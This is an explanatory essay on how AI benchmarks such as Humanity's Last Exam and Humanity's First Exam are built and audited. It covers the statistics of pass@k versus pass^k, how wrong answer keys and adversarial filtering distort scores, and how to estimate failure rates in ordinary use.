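The adversary models of 2020 were small, and paid members of the public could find their mistakes in a few attempts. For Humanity's Last Exam, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI turned to academic specialists instead. They announced a worldwide call for questions on 16 September 2024 and closed it on 15 November, two weeks later than planned. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, they paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, using the full $500,000 prize fund. Contributors of accepted questions could also become co-authors of the paper.

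Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, describe how they chose the questions:

1. The contributor submits a question with a definite answer that a program can check.
2. Several leading models attempt it. If the question asks for a short answer, every model must fail. If it is multiple-choice, one model may be right, because that could be a lucky guess.
3. Reviewers with graduate training comment on the question, and the contributor revises it.
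4. The organisers and other experts decide whether to accept it.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to write questions that the models would get wrong, and about 13,000 questions did so and went on to review. The organisers invited the public to report errors after release and kept a private set of questions to check whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

A question can defeat every model because it is difficult or because its reference answer is wrong. Step 2 can't separate these cases, so the review has to catch the wrong answers. The first release had more than 3,000 questions. According to Scale AI, the organisers settled on 2,500 in April 2025, after removing questions with reported errors and others that were too easy to look up. The next section covers outside audits of the remaining questions.

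Scores were very low at first and have risen quickly:

| Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.3% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI's deep research | 26.6% |
| January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 38.3% |
| Later in 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% |

The first two figures appear in Neuroscience News' *Humanity's Last Exam* and the third in Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam — which its creators say is the toughest*. The others come from Fortune (2025), the University of Sydney (2026) and Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the organisers changed the questions in April 2025 and the systems ran under different conditions. Deep research, for instance, is an agent that spends up to half an hour gathering information for a task. Live Science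 also reports 48.4% for Gemini 3, ten points above the table's figure, probably for a different version or setting.

The lowest scores in the table are partly a result of the filter. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the adversary models, so the organisers had already removed most of the questions they could answer. GPT-4o still scored above zero, partly because the filter allowed for lucky guesses, but mainly because models don't always give the same answer twice. A model that solves a question one time in ten will usually fail it during the filter and may then solve it in the exam.

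The questions were also hard for a model that wasn't used to filter them. DeepSeek's R1, which came out two months after submissions closed, scored only about 9%, according to Fortune. If the filter had only selected questions that exposed quirks of particular models, a new model from another company should have done much better.

Models have now solved so much of the exam that testers have started replacing it. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the original among its legacy tests and uses a version called HLE-Diamond in its current index. The Center for AI Safety maintains another version, HLE-Rolling, and has corrected it for a year with outside experts' help. The September 2026 edition also replaces some easy questions with harder ones from a reserve. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* recommends switching to HLE-Rolling when models reach the original's "noise ceiling",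 the point where errors in the exam prevent scores from rising much further.

### Success at least once and success every time

A score on Humanity's Last Exam normally comes from one attempt per question. When a model's answers vary, a tester can run it several times and count in two different ways. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k are correct. If a model has the same chance p of solving a question on every attempt, and the attempts are independent, then:

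pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

At p = 0.97, pass@4 is more than 99.999%, but pass^4 is 0.97⁴, or about 89%. A model that seems almost perfect on single attempts will therefore fail at least once in four attempts on about one question in nine.

This calculation applies to one question, and an average over many questions can hide very different patterns of failure. For example, two models could both score 97% on single attempts even if one always fails the same 3 questions in every 100 and always solves the others, while the other has a 3% chance of failing any question.

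| | Single attempt | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails the same questions | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Fails at random | 97% | 100% | 89% |

A model that gets a question wrong may lack the ability to answer it, in which case asking again won't help, or it may have the ability but not use it every time. Only repeated attempts can distinguish these two cases.

To estimate pass^k, a tester usually records more than k attempts. If c out of n attempts were correct, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k correct attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any k:

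estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For example, with five correct answers in six attempts, there are 15 ways to choose four attempts, and 5 of these contain only correct answers. The estimate of pass^4 is therefore 5/15, or one third.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models solve elementary tasks every time. Google DeepMind built the benchmark around pass^4 and released it on 24 November 2026. In one question, models see a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, they see a neon sign and must name the colour of the third letter of each word.

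Kelly and colleagues began with mistakes that people had posted on social media after the release of new models. They expanded these into 500 trial questions and sorted them by the skill involved, which gave 23 skills, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Then they wrote new seed questions for each skill. A seed had to meet these conditions:

- It tests a single skill, so that a failure points to a cause.
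- At least one of five adversary models gets it wrong at least once in four attempts. The five were GPT-5.5, two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and two from Google's Gemini 3.1 series (Pro and the smaller Flash-Lite).
- It passes a *simplicity* test: the task and the mistake are easy to explain.
- It passes a *relatability* test: people can solve it by common sense or by looking, without special knowledge.
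- It passes a *shock value* test: a leading model's failure on it would seem absurd, given what else the model can do.

The process of building Humanity's First Exam produced 321 seed questions. The finished exam contains 136 families, each made up of a seed and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The resulting 544 questions cover 20 of the 23 skills. Of the 136 families, 79 use images and 57 use only text. The builders published 112 questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

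Eighteen models answered each question six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The main score is *family pass^4*, which gives a model credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. *Family pass@4* is more lenient, and Faisal describes it as solving a family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap.

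The best five models each answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly on single attempts, including GPT-6.2 Astra at 97.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol at 97.3% and Gemini 4 Neon at 96.8%. All five had a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%, ranging from 92.4% for Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

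As with ASyMOB's variants, a model that misses one question in a family tends to miss the others. The builders therefore treat each family as a single unit when they calculate margins of error (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). With 136 families, a score of 92.4% has a margin of roughly 4 or 5 points either way. Astra's lead over Carbon is clearly larger than that, but a lead of two or three points would mean little.

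Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. According to Rojas, the two largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Images appear in 58% of the questions, so the models were about twice as likely to fail on a question with an image as on one without. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with images than with text.

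### Lapses or missing abilities?

Kelly and colleagues interpret the gap as inconsistency, meaning that the models can do these tasks but don't always do them. Their published scores allow a rough check. If Astra's mistakes were independent lapses, each with a probability of 2.2%, it would get all 16 answers right in 0.978¹⁶, or about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families.

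Astra's mistakes are concentrated in a small share of families. With 2.2% of answers wrong, it makes an average of 0.35 mistakes per family of 16 answers. Only 7.6% of families contain any mistakes, so those families must average 0.35/0.076, or between four and five mistakes each. If the mistakes were independent, that average would be barely more than one. A family would have four mistakes if Astra always failed one of its four questions and always solved the other three, though other patterns could give the same average.

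How to repair the model depends on the pattern of its failures. If Astra fails one variant every time, it has a specific weakness, perhaps in counting overlapping objects. If its mistakes are scattered over all four variants, it has the ability but uses it unreliably. A family pass@4 of 100% doesn't rule out a specific weakness if one correct answer anywhere in the family is enough. Comparing pass@4 with pass^4 for each question separately would distinguish the two cases.

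People also get some of these "elementary" questions wrong. Four people attempted each seed, and the builders kept only the seeds that at least three of them answered correctly. According to Faisal, these people averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the leading models' scores, although the models also had to answer the variants. Someone with a 90.8% chance on each question would get all four questions in a family right only 68% of the time, assuming independent mistakes, though people may well make fewer mistakes when they check their work. The exam shows that the best models still make mistakes that look strange to people, but it doesn't show that they are less reliable than an ordinary person.

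### How hard is it for a question to get in?

Both exams consist of questions that models got wrong, but a question can enter the First Exam much more easily. Five models with four attempts each make 20 attempts, and a single error is enough. If each model solves a question 98% of the time, the chance of at least one error is:

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

About one in three such questions would meet the condition, even though no model has real trouble with them. The table compares this rule with a strict one, under which five models get one attempt each and all must fail. The strict rule is similar to the one for short-answer questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

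| Each model's success rate on the question | Chance of entry if one error in 20 attempts is enough | Chance of entry if all five models must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2% | almost zero |
| 98% | 33% | 1 in 300 million |
| 90% | 88% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 10% | almost 100% | 59% |

The calculation treats the models as equally good and their mistakes as independent. But models share some weaknesses, which makes it more likely that all five fail together. They also differ in strength. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is a small, fast model, and its mistakes count as much as the others'. If it solves a question 80% of the time and the other four models always solve it, the question still has a 59% chance of being included.

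The First Exam is therefore only mildly adversarial in its use of models. Its filter removes questions that all five models find trivial and does little else. This fits the results, since the leading models solved 96% to 98% of the questions on a single attempt, whereas the best model solved 8.3% of Humanity's Last Exam at its launch. (The models that took the First Exam also include newer ones than those in the filter, which raises their scores.)

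People did more of the adversarial selection than the models did. The builders took their list of skills from mistakes that had spread on social media, and the shock value test favours mistakes that look absurd. They are still looking for failures in the same way, through a public contest that runs until 15 December and offers $50,000 in prizes for everyday questions that current models get wrong. A question about a dull but common task has little chance of entering the exam, because a mistake on it would surprise nobody.

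### The limit of ability and the reliability of easy work

Humanity's Last Exam measures how far a model's knowledge and reasoning extend. Phan and colleagues say that a high score would indicate expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but not the ability to do research independently. The First Exam measures how reliably a model does things that are well within its abilities. Single attempts would barely distinguish the leading models, because their scores are so close together. Requiring 16 correct answers in a row spreads the scores out. If mistakes are independent, a model that succeeds on 98% of single attempts has a 72% chance of meeting this requirement, while one that succeeds on 96% has a 52% chance.

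Anthropic's models hold the top places in Artificial Analysis' ranking for Humanity's Last Exam, with 61.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 59.1% for Claude Fable 5.1. On the First Exam, however, the newer Fable 5.2 came behind at least five models from OpenAI and Google. The comparison is loose because the versions differ, but it suggests buyers shouldn't assume the model with the best expert knowledge is also the steadiest.

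The choice between pass@k and pass^k depends largely on whether someone can check the answers. Pass@k may be enough for a mathematician who wants a computer-verifiable proof, since only one of ten attempts has to succeed and the checker will find it. The same is true of an integral that the user can check by differentiation. Without a way to check, the user can't tell which of the ten attempts succeeded, and pass@k exaggerates how useful the model is. Pass^k is the better guide for an agent that processes invoices overnight without supervision.

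The gap between the two measures also appears on questions that builders didn't choose for shock value. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* tests agents on two existing benchmarks, GAIA for general assistants and τ-bench for customer service. Every model showed a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k. Over 24 months of model development, accuracy on these benchmarks rose steadily, but overall reliability, which also covers qualities such as robustness and predictability, improved only slightly.

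## How does selecting for failure distort a benchmark?

Benchmark builders who keep the questions that models get wrong are looking for difficult ones. But a model can also fail because the answer key is wrong, because it was unlucky on that attempt, or because the question hits a weakness that other models don't share. A filter based on failures keeps all of these questions, so the finished benchmark can make models look worse than they are, show progress where there has been none, or rank models in the wrong order.

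### Wrong answer keys

An *answer-key error* is a question whose reference answer is wrong or that has no single right answer. A model that answers such a question correctly still loses the point. Better models make fewer real mistakes but lose at least as many points to answer-key errors, so these false failures make up a larger share of their total failures.

Let k be the share of questions with wrong keys, and e the model's error rate on the sound ones. If a wrong key always contradicts the model, then:

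share of apparent failures that are false = k / (k + (1 − k)e)

The table applies this to 1,000 questions, of which 3% (30) have wrong keys.

| Error rate on sound questions | Real failures | False failures | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 388 | 30 | 7% |
| 5% | 49 | 30 | 38% |
| 1% | 10 | 30 | 76% |

All three rows use the same keys. Half of the apparent failures are false once the model's error rate on sound questions falls to about 3%, which equals the share of wrong keys. The formula overstates the problem if the model sometimes makes the same mistake as the person who wrote the key.

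A filter that keeps only the questions models get wrong also tends to keep questions with wrong answer keys, which raises their share of the benchmark. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made about 70,000 attempts to write questions the models would fail, and about 13,000 succeeded. If, for illustration, 3% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and no model matched any of them, all 2,100 would have passed the filter and made up 16% of the 13,000. Expert review would then have removed some of these mistakes, but reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

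### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, tried its agent on the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and found some of the answers puzzling. Its staff then checked the text-only questions in these subjects with outside experts and their own software, and found that published research directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

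One question is what the rarest noble gas on Earth was in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that people have only made five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that researchers who study the Earth's noble gases don't count it. Models get the question wrong because its answer depends on a doubtful reading of "noble gas" and "terrestrial matter", so knowing more chemistry would hardly help.

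The exam's organisers, Phan and colleagues, responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers overall and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% rises to 25% if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, which is closer to FutureHouse's approach. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% may therefore come from how disagreements were counted. The organisers add that experts disagree about as often on other difficult benchmarks, and that physicians often disagree about complex cases.

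Disagreement doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong, so the organisers have a point. But they had asked for questions with one definite answer, and a question that experts disagree on doesn't meet that condition. Disputed answers can also make up a larger share of a stronger model's failures. If all of them, 15.4% of the exam, counted against every model, they would account for about 17% of the failures of o1, which scored 8.0% in the organisers' own tests, and about 40% of those of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61.4% in 2026. These are rough upper estimates, since some models will have matched some of the disputed answers.

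In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. They work at the Chinese company Alibaba, some of them on the team that develops its Qwen models, which were among the models they tested. Outside experts first judged each question and answer. Several leading models also attempted each question eight times, which helped the reviewers spot answers that models consistently contradicted. If a question looked repairable, two teams of experts independently proposed corrections and a third group made the final decision.

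The reviewers found 668 questions sound and repaired 1,143. The other 689 remain uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise or evidence to settle them. The 668 sound questions are 27% of the total, but more of the original answers may have been right. Some repairs changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, and an uncertain question may be sound.

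One repaired question concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks how often the second model should accept the draft if both models are identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because computer hardware introduces small numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, as the theory predicts. The original answer may well be correct for a real machine, so the problem seems to be partly that the question was ambiguous. Other errors were clearer. For example, the answer key to a medical question gave the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage that causes complete paralysis of one eye-muscle nerve.

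Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions and list scores for seven. The last two columns of the table cover only questions whose wording or answer they changed.

| Model | Original exam | HLE-Verified | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
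| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Scores rose by 8 to 12 points, but the order of the models stayed the same, apart from a broken tie, so the errors had distorted the scores much more than the ranking. Alibaba's own model gained no more than the others.

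For most of the models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on the changed questions, so the changed questions must make up roughly a quarter of the text-only exam. Grok 4.1 solved 43% of the changed questions after correction but, based on that share, only an estimated 24% of the others. GPT-5.2 solved 52% of the changed questions and an estimated 40% of the others. The filter should produce this gap, because sound questions had to be hard to get into the exam, while easy questions could get in if a wrong key caused every model's correct answer to be marked wrong.

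That difference has two other possible explanations. The questions outside the changed group probably include uncertain ones, whose keys may also be wrong. Because models helped to find and repair the errors, the new keys may also lean towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, but if they trusted the models too much, models' scores on the corrected exam would be too high.

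### Questions that every model fails

If every model fails a question, it is either very hard or faulty. The data company DatologyAI checked how often each was true when it built DatBench, a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. According to *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations* (2026), the team ran 27 small models on 33 existing datasets and set aside the questions that all of them got wrong. It then gave GPT-5.2 each of these questions with its official answer, and removed those the model flagged as ambiguous, wrongly labelled or impossible to answer at the image's resolution.

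The published counts add up to 20,408 questions that every model failed, about 4% of the total. The team removed 14,514 of these, or 71%. The share removed was 91% for questions about book covers and 86% for driving scenes, where the images were often too blurred, but only 49% for a set of university-level exam questions and 43% for competition mathematics. How strongly universal failure indicates a faulty question therefore depends on the dataset.

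These percentages depend on one model's judgement. The team accepted that GPT-5.2 might mistake valid specialist reasoning for a fault, and preferred losing some good questions to keeping bad ones. Like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, the review covered only failures, so it doesn't show how many of the questions that models passed were also faulty.

### Finding bad keys from the pattern of answers

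A tester can also look for wrong answer keys by comparing which models fail a question. Strong models should do better than weak ones, so if the weak models match the key more often, the key may be wrong.

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human exams, expresses this as a formula. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a version with four numbers for each question. The chance that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key is:

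P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

In this formula, e is the constant 2.718…, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a very weak model matches the answer key is c, which is about 25% for a question with four options. The chance for a very strong model is d, which should be close to 100% if the key is right.

Suppose a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, with ability measured in standard deviations from the average model. If the key is right and d = 1, a model two standard deviations below average matches the key 26% of the time, and a model two standard deviations above average does so 99% of the time. If the key is wrong and d = 0, the rates fall to 25% and less than 1%. Weak models guess in both cases, so the error shows only in the strong models' results.

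Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flag the question if the second version fits the results better. They applied this method to 114 models and 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some questions require choosing the best of several replies. In one about business etiquette in Japan, the supposedly better reply includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

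The method flagged 874 questions, and 81% of them were wrongly labelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of those it didn't flag. Among the 200 most suspicious, leaving out matters of taste, 95% had wrong labels. GPT-5.4 made these judgements after reading other models' arguments for and against each label, since nobody could check 20,000 questions by hand. A mistake shared by most strong models could therefore cause errors in both the method and GPT-5.4's check of it. A much simpler rule, counting how many of the ten best models disagree with the answer key, did almost as well, with wrong labels on 91.5% of its top 200.

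The main false alarms come from questions with a plausible wrong answer. On six expert-written science questions, weak models guessed at random while stronger ones chose the same wrong answer. An incorrect answer key produces the same pattern, so Land and Bikel recommend reviewing flagged questions rather than changing their answers automatically.

The method also needs many models and some variation in their answers. With only seven models, its accuracy on the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% to 71%. If every model gives the same answer to a question, there is no pattern to analyse, so Land and Bikel had to remove such questions before fitting the formula. These included 27 that every ordinary language model got wrong, which they inspected by hand. A strict adversarial filter keeps only the questions that all its models fail, so a builder should run the analysis on the candidate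 questions before filtering, or wait until newer models have taken the finished exam.

DatBench considers 27 models too few for item response theory and instead uses a correlation that measures whether the models that solve a question also have high overall scores. The correlation is negative if weaker models do better on the question than stronger ones, and DatBench gives such questions the lowest priority.

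A wrong answer key can also raise a model's score. Land and Bikel tested six reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. One agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on questions about which reply is better, compared with 38% for the others. The benchmark's questions may have been in its training data, or its developers may have tuned it to similar data, but its answers alone can't show which.

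### Failures that happen by chance

Even with a perfect answer key, some failures are bad luck. Suppose a model takes a 1,000-question test. It has a 95% chance of solving each of 900 easy questions and a 30% chance of solving each of 100 hard ones, so its true success rate is 88.5%. On one attempt, it will fail about 45 easy questions and 70 hard ones. A builder who keeps only the failures has a benchmark of about 115 questions on which the model has so far scored zero.

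Now the same model attempts the 115 questions again. It should solve about 43 of the 45 easy ones and 21 of the 70 hard ones, or 64 in total. Its score rises from 0% to about 55%, although the model has not changed. If the developers had released an update between the two attempts, they might have credited the update with the whole improvement.

The builder can reduce this effect by requiring more than one failure:

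| Rule for keeping a question | Questions kept | Hard questions among them | Score on the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fails once | 115 | 70 | 55% |
| Model fails twice in a row | 51 | 49 | 33% |
| Model fails three times in a row | 34 | 34 | 30% |

A second attempt removes nearly all the easy questions but also loses 21 of the hard ones. A third removes few easy questions and loses another 15 hard ones, so it is hardly worthwhile here. Under any of these rules, the score on the next attempt can't fall below 30%, because that is the model's real success rate on the hard questions. A new score above zero is therefore not evidence of progress by itself.

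Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. Francis Galton described it in the 1880s after finding that the children of very tall parents were usually tall but not as tall as their parents. An extreme result is often partly due to luck, and luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement. The effect also works in the other direction, so a model that retries the questions it solved last time will usually do worse, as in the earlier example of word problems with altered numbers.

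The adversary models for Humanity's Last Exam had all failed every short-answer question that was admitted, yet they scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished exam, according to Phan and colleagues. Multiple-choice questions explain part of this. The rebound is small because most of the questions were far beyond these models. It would be much larger for an exam like Humanity's First Exam, where the models usually succeed and a single error was enough to admit a question.

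Economists call a closely related effect the *winner's curse*. Three petroleum engineers described it in 1971 for auctions of offshore drilling rights. Each company estimates how much oil a site contains, and the one with the highest estimate tends to bid the most. The winner is therefore likely to have overestimated, even if the companies' estimates are right on average.

Testers who search for a model's weaknesses run the same risk when they pick out the worst result. Suppose a tester tries 20 skills with 50 questions each, and the model's true failure rate is 10% for every skill. By chance alone, the worst of the 20 will show a failure rate of about 18.5% on average. A tester who reports only that skill is reporting a weakness that doesn't exist. An automated search that focuses on whichever skill has failed most will choose it too, although further questions should gradually correct the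 estimate. This is one reason to expect that many proposed failure modes won't recur, and about half of those that ProbeAgent's developers tested properly did not.

### The penalty for the adversary model

In the example, the builder chose the 115 questions because one model, A, failed them. Suppose model B is equally good, also with 900 easy questions and 100 hard ones, but the questions it finds hard are unrelated to the ones A finds hard. On the 115 questions that A failed, B should score its usual 88.5%, while A scores only 55% even on a fresh attempt. The two equally good models are now 33 points apart because the builder selected the questions using only A's failures.

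Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested for this effect in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They filtered four datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense, using AFLite, which removes questions whose answers weak classifiers can predict from an adversary model's internal representations. They used each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on the filtered datasets. The models are small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but the design isolates the effect of the choice of adversary.

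Stronger adversaries generally produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the sentence datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives about 33%. On three of the datasets, however, the weakest models did slightly better when the adversary was stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb, and that a weak adversary leaves behind the questions on which those rules fail.

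The ranking of the models also depended on the adversary. Strong adversaries changed the order drastically on the sentence datasets, while better models still tended to score higher on the common-sense datasets, though not in a consistent order. Some of this instability is probably noise. With the strongest adversaries, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the sentence tests, so neighbouring models were often less than a point apart. Even with 1,000 questions left, each score would have a margin of error of about three points.

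The adversaries themselves dropped in rank, which noise doesn't explain. Phang and colleagues compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank on a test it had helped to filter. Almost all the models fell, most of them by several places, and none rose. The few that didn't fall were the weakest, which had little or no room to drop. The copy of the model that took the test was trained separately from the copy that did the filtering, and the two shared only their original training on large amounts of text. The penalty therefore can't be due to one unlucky training run, and it extends to relatives of the adversary.

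The third finding is that the stronger the adversary, the larger the share of remaining questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Five annotators had labelled each question in the sentence datasets, and the majority decided the official answer. They nearly always agreed on the questions that AFLite removed first. Some of the disputed questions may be hard, some ambiguous and some wrongly labelled, and the study doesn't separate these. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, the comparison between models then depends on the questions with the least certain answers.

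Phang and colleagues found similar signs in benchmarks where people had written questions to fool a model. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, most models did no better than guessing, but RoBERTa-large, the model the writers had tried to fool, did clearly worse. This evidence is weaker because there were only two adversary models to compare.

Selecting questions that certain models fail puts those models at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage may be smaller when most questions are too hard for every model. DeepSeek R1's low score on Humanity's Last Exam suggests this, since R1 was not used to select the questions.

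### Is it still worth selecting failures?

Unselected questions also make a flawed benchmark, because good models solve nearly all of them. Suppose one model solves 980 of 1,000 questions and another solves 990. If both always solve the same 800, the builder can remove those 800 without losing any information about which model is better. The scores become 90% and 95%, and each test needs only a fifth as many questions. The gap looks five times as large but still consists of ten questions, so the comparison is no more certain. Filtering works here only because it treats both models alike, unlike a filter based on one model's failures.

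Selecting failures is also an efficient way to find wrong answer keys. If 3% of 1,000 questions have wrong keys that always contradict the model, and the model errs on 5% of the sound questions, about 79 questions will look like failures, including all 30 with wrong keys. An expert who reviews those 79 will find as many wrong keys as one who reviews all 1,000. Phang and colleagues also defend the disputed questions, provided testers stop scoring them as simply right or wrong. A model could instead predict how people's answers divide, for example that three in five annotators would choose "contradicts".

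Phang and colleagues conclude that adversarial benchmarks can be useful but advise against measuring a benchmark's difficulty with the models used to build it. The simplest way for builders to limit the distortions is to select questions using one set of attempts and calculate scores from a fresh set. When developers test an update, they should also rerun the old version on the same questions. In the example above, the old version would score 55% on the second attempt, so the new version would have to score clearly higher than 55% to count as an improvement.

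A retest removes the effect of luck but not the penalty for the adversary model. To address that penalty, the builder needs several adversary models, preferably from different developers. If the builder keeps every question that A or B fails once, both models score about 73% on a retest, so the comparison between them is fair again. But a third model with different weaknesses would still score 88.5%. The builder should therefore report which models took part in the filtering and, ideally, which of them failed each question. Others could then check whether a new model's lead disappears on questions that the other models didn't help to select.

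Using more adversaries doesn't help with disputed questions, because in Phang and colleagues' experiments strong adversaries of every kind selected disproportionately for them. Only people with the relevant expertise can resolve these questions, and they should do so after the filtering, when faulty questions make up a larger share of what is left. Solving each question before seeing the official answer will make them less inclined to defer to it. They should also check some of the questions that models passed, because a model that makes the same mistake as the answer key is marked correct. The builder should publish the rule for flagging a question, since changing that rule alone moved the estimate for Humanity's Last Exam from 18% to 25%.

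Finally, the builder can set aside a random sample of the candidate questions before filtering, as a control set. With 400 questions, a model whose true success rate is 88.5% will usually score within about three points of that rate. If a model improves sharply on the selected failures but not on the control set, the likely causes are chance or training aimed at the selected questions. If two models rank in opposite orders on the two sets, the filter may have penalised one of them. The control set also shows how common wrong answer keys were before the filter concentrated them. It represents only the questions contributors chose to submit, which may have little in common with the questions users ask.

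## How often will the system fail in ordinary use?

A list of failures shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. Suppose a search finds 15 inputs for which a booking program charges the wrong price. The company has a serious problem if customers enter such inputs ten times a day, but it hardly matters if they enter one every ten years. The list is the same in both cases because it doesn't show how often customers enter those inputs.

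### What a run without failures shows

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to draw inputs at random from the distribution of use and check the outputs. If the system fails on a share p of all uses, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect run:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

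After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. More generally, after n tests without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence and 4.6/n at 99%. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to about 4.7/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all passed | Time at one test per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 hours |
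| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 570 years |

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car company that considers one accident worse than losing 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company should release the car only if it crashes less than once per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, the car would have to drive 300 million miles without a crash for the company to be 95% confident of that.

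The rule also depends on where the tests come from. A perfect score on Hebisch's 10,335 random integrals would put the failure rate below 0.03%, but only for integrals from that generator. Variants of the same seed don't count as independent tests. The rule also covers only failures that the oracle detects, so if the oracle misses half of all failures, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

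### Testing the risky cases more often

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of tests by choosing risky inputs more often than users do, then giving each of them less weight in the result. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in ordinary use and q(x) its probability in the test. Let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The estimated failure rate after n tests is:

estimate = (w(x₁)f(x₁) + w(x₂)f(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)f(xₙ)) / n, where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

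Suppose users enter a certain kind of input once in 10,000 uses, and the system fails on 30% of these inputs. The tester runs 100 trials, 50 with inputs of this kind and 50 with other ordinary inputs, and sees about 15 failures. The risky inputs make up 0.0001 of ordinary use but 0.5 of the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate in ordinary use is 15 × 0.0002/100 = 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. Random testing would need about 33,000 trials on average to find one such failure.

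The estimate depends on knowing how often the risky inputs occur in use. If they occur once in 1,000 uses, the system fails in 3 of every 10,000 uses, but if they occur once in 100,000, it fails in 3 of every million. The tester sees about 15 failures whatever the frequency, and so can't tell from the test results that the frequency used in the estimate is wrong.

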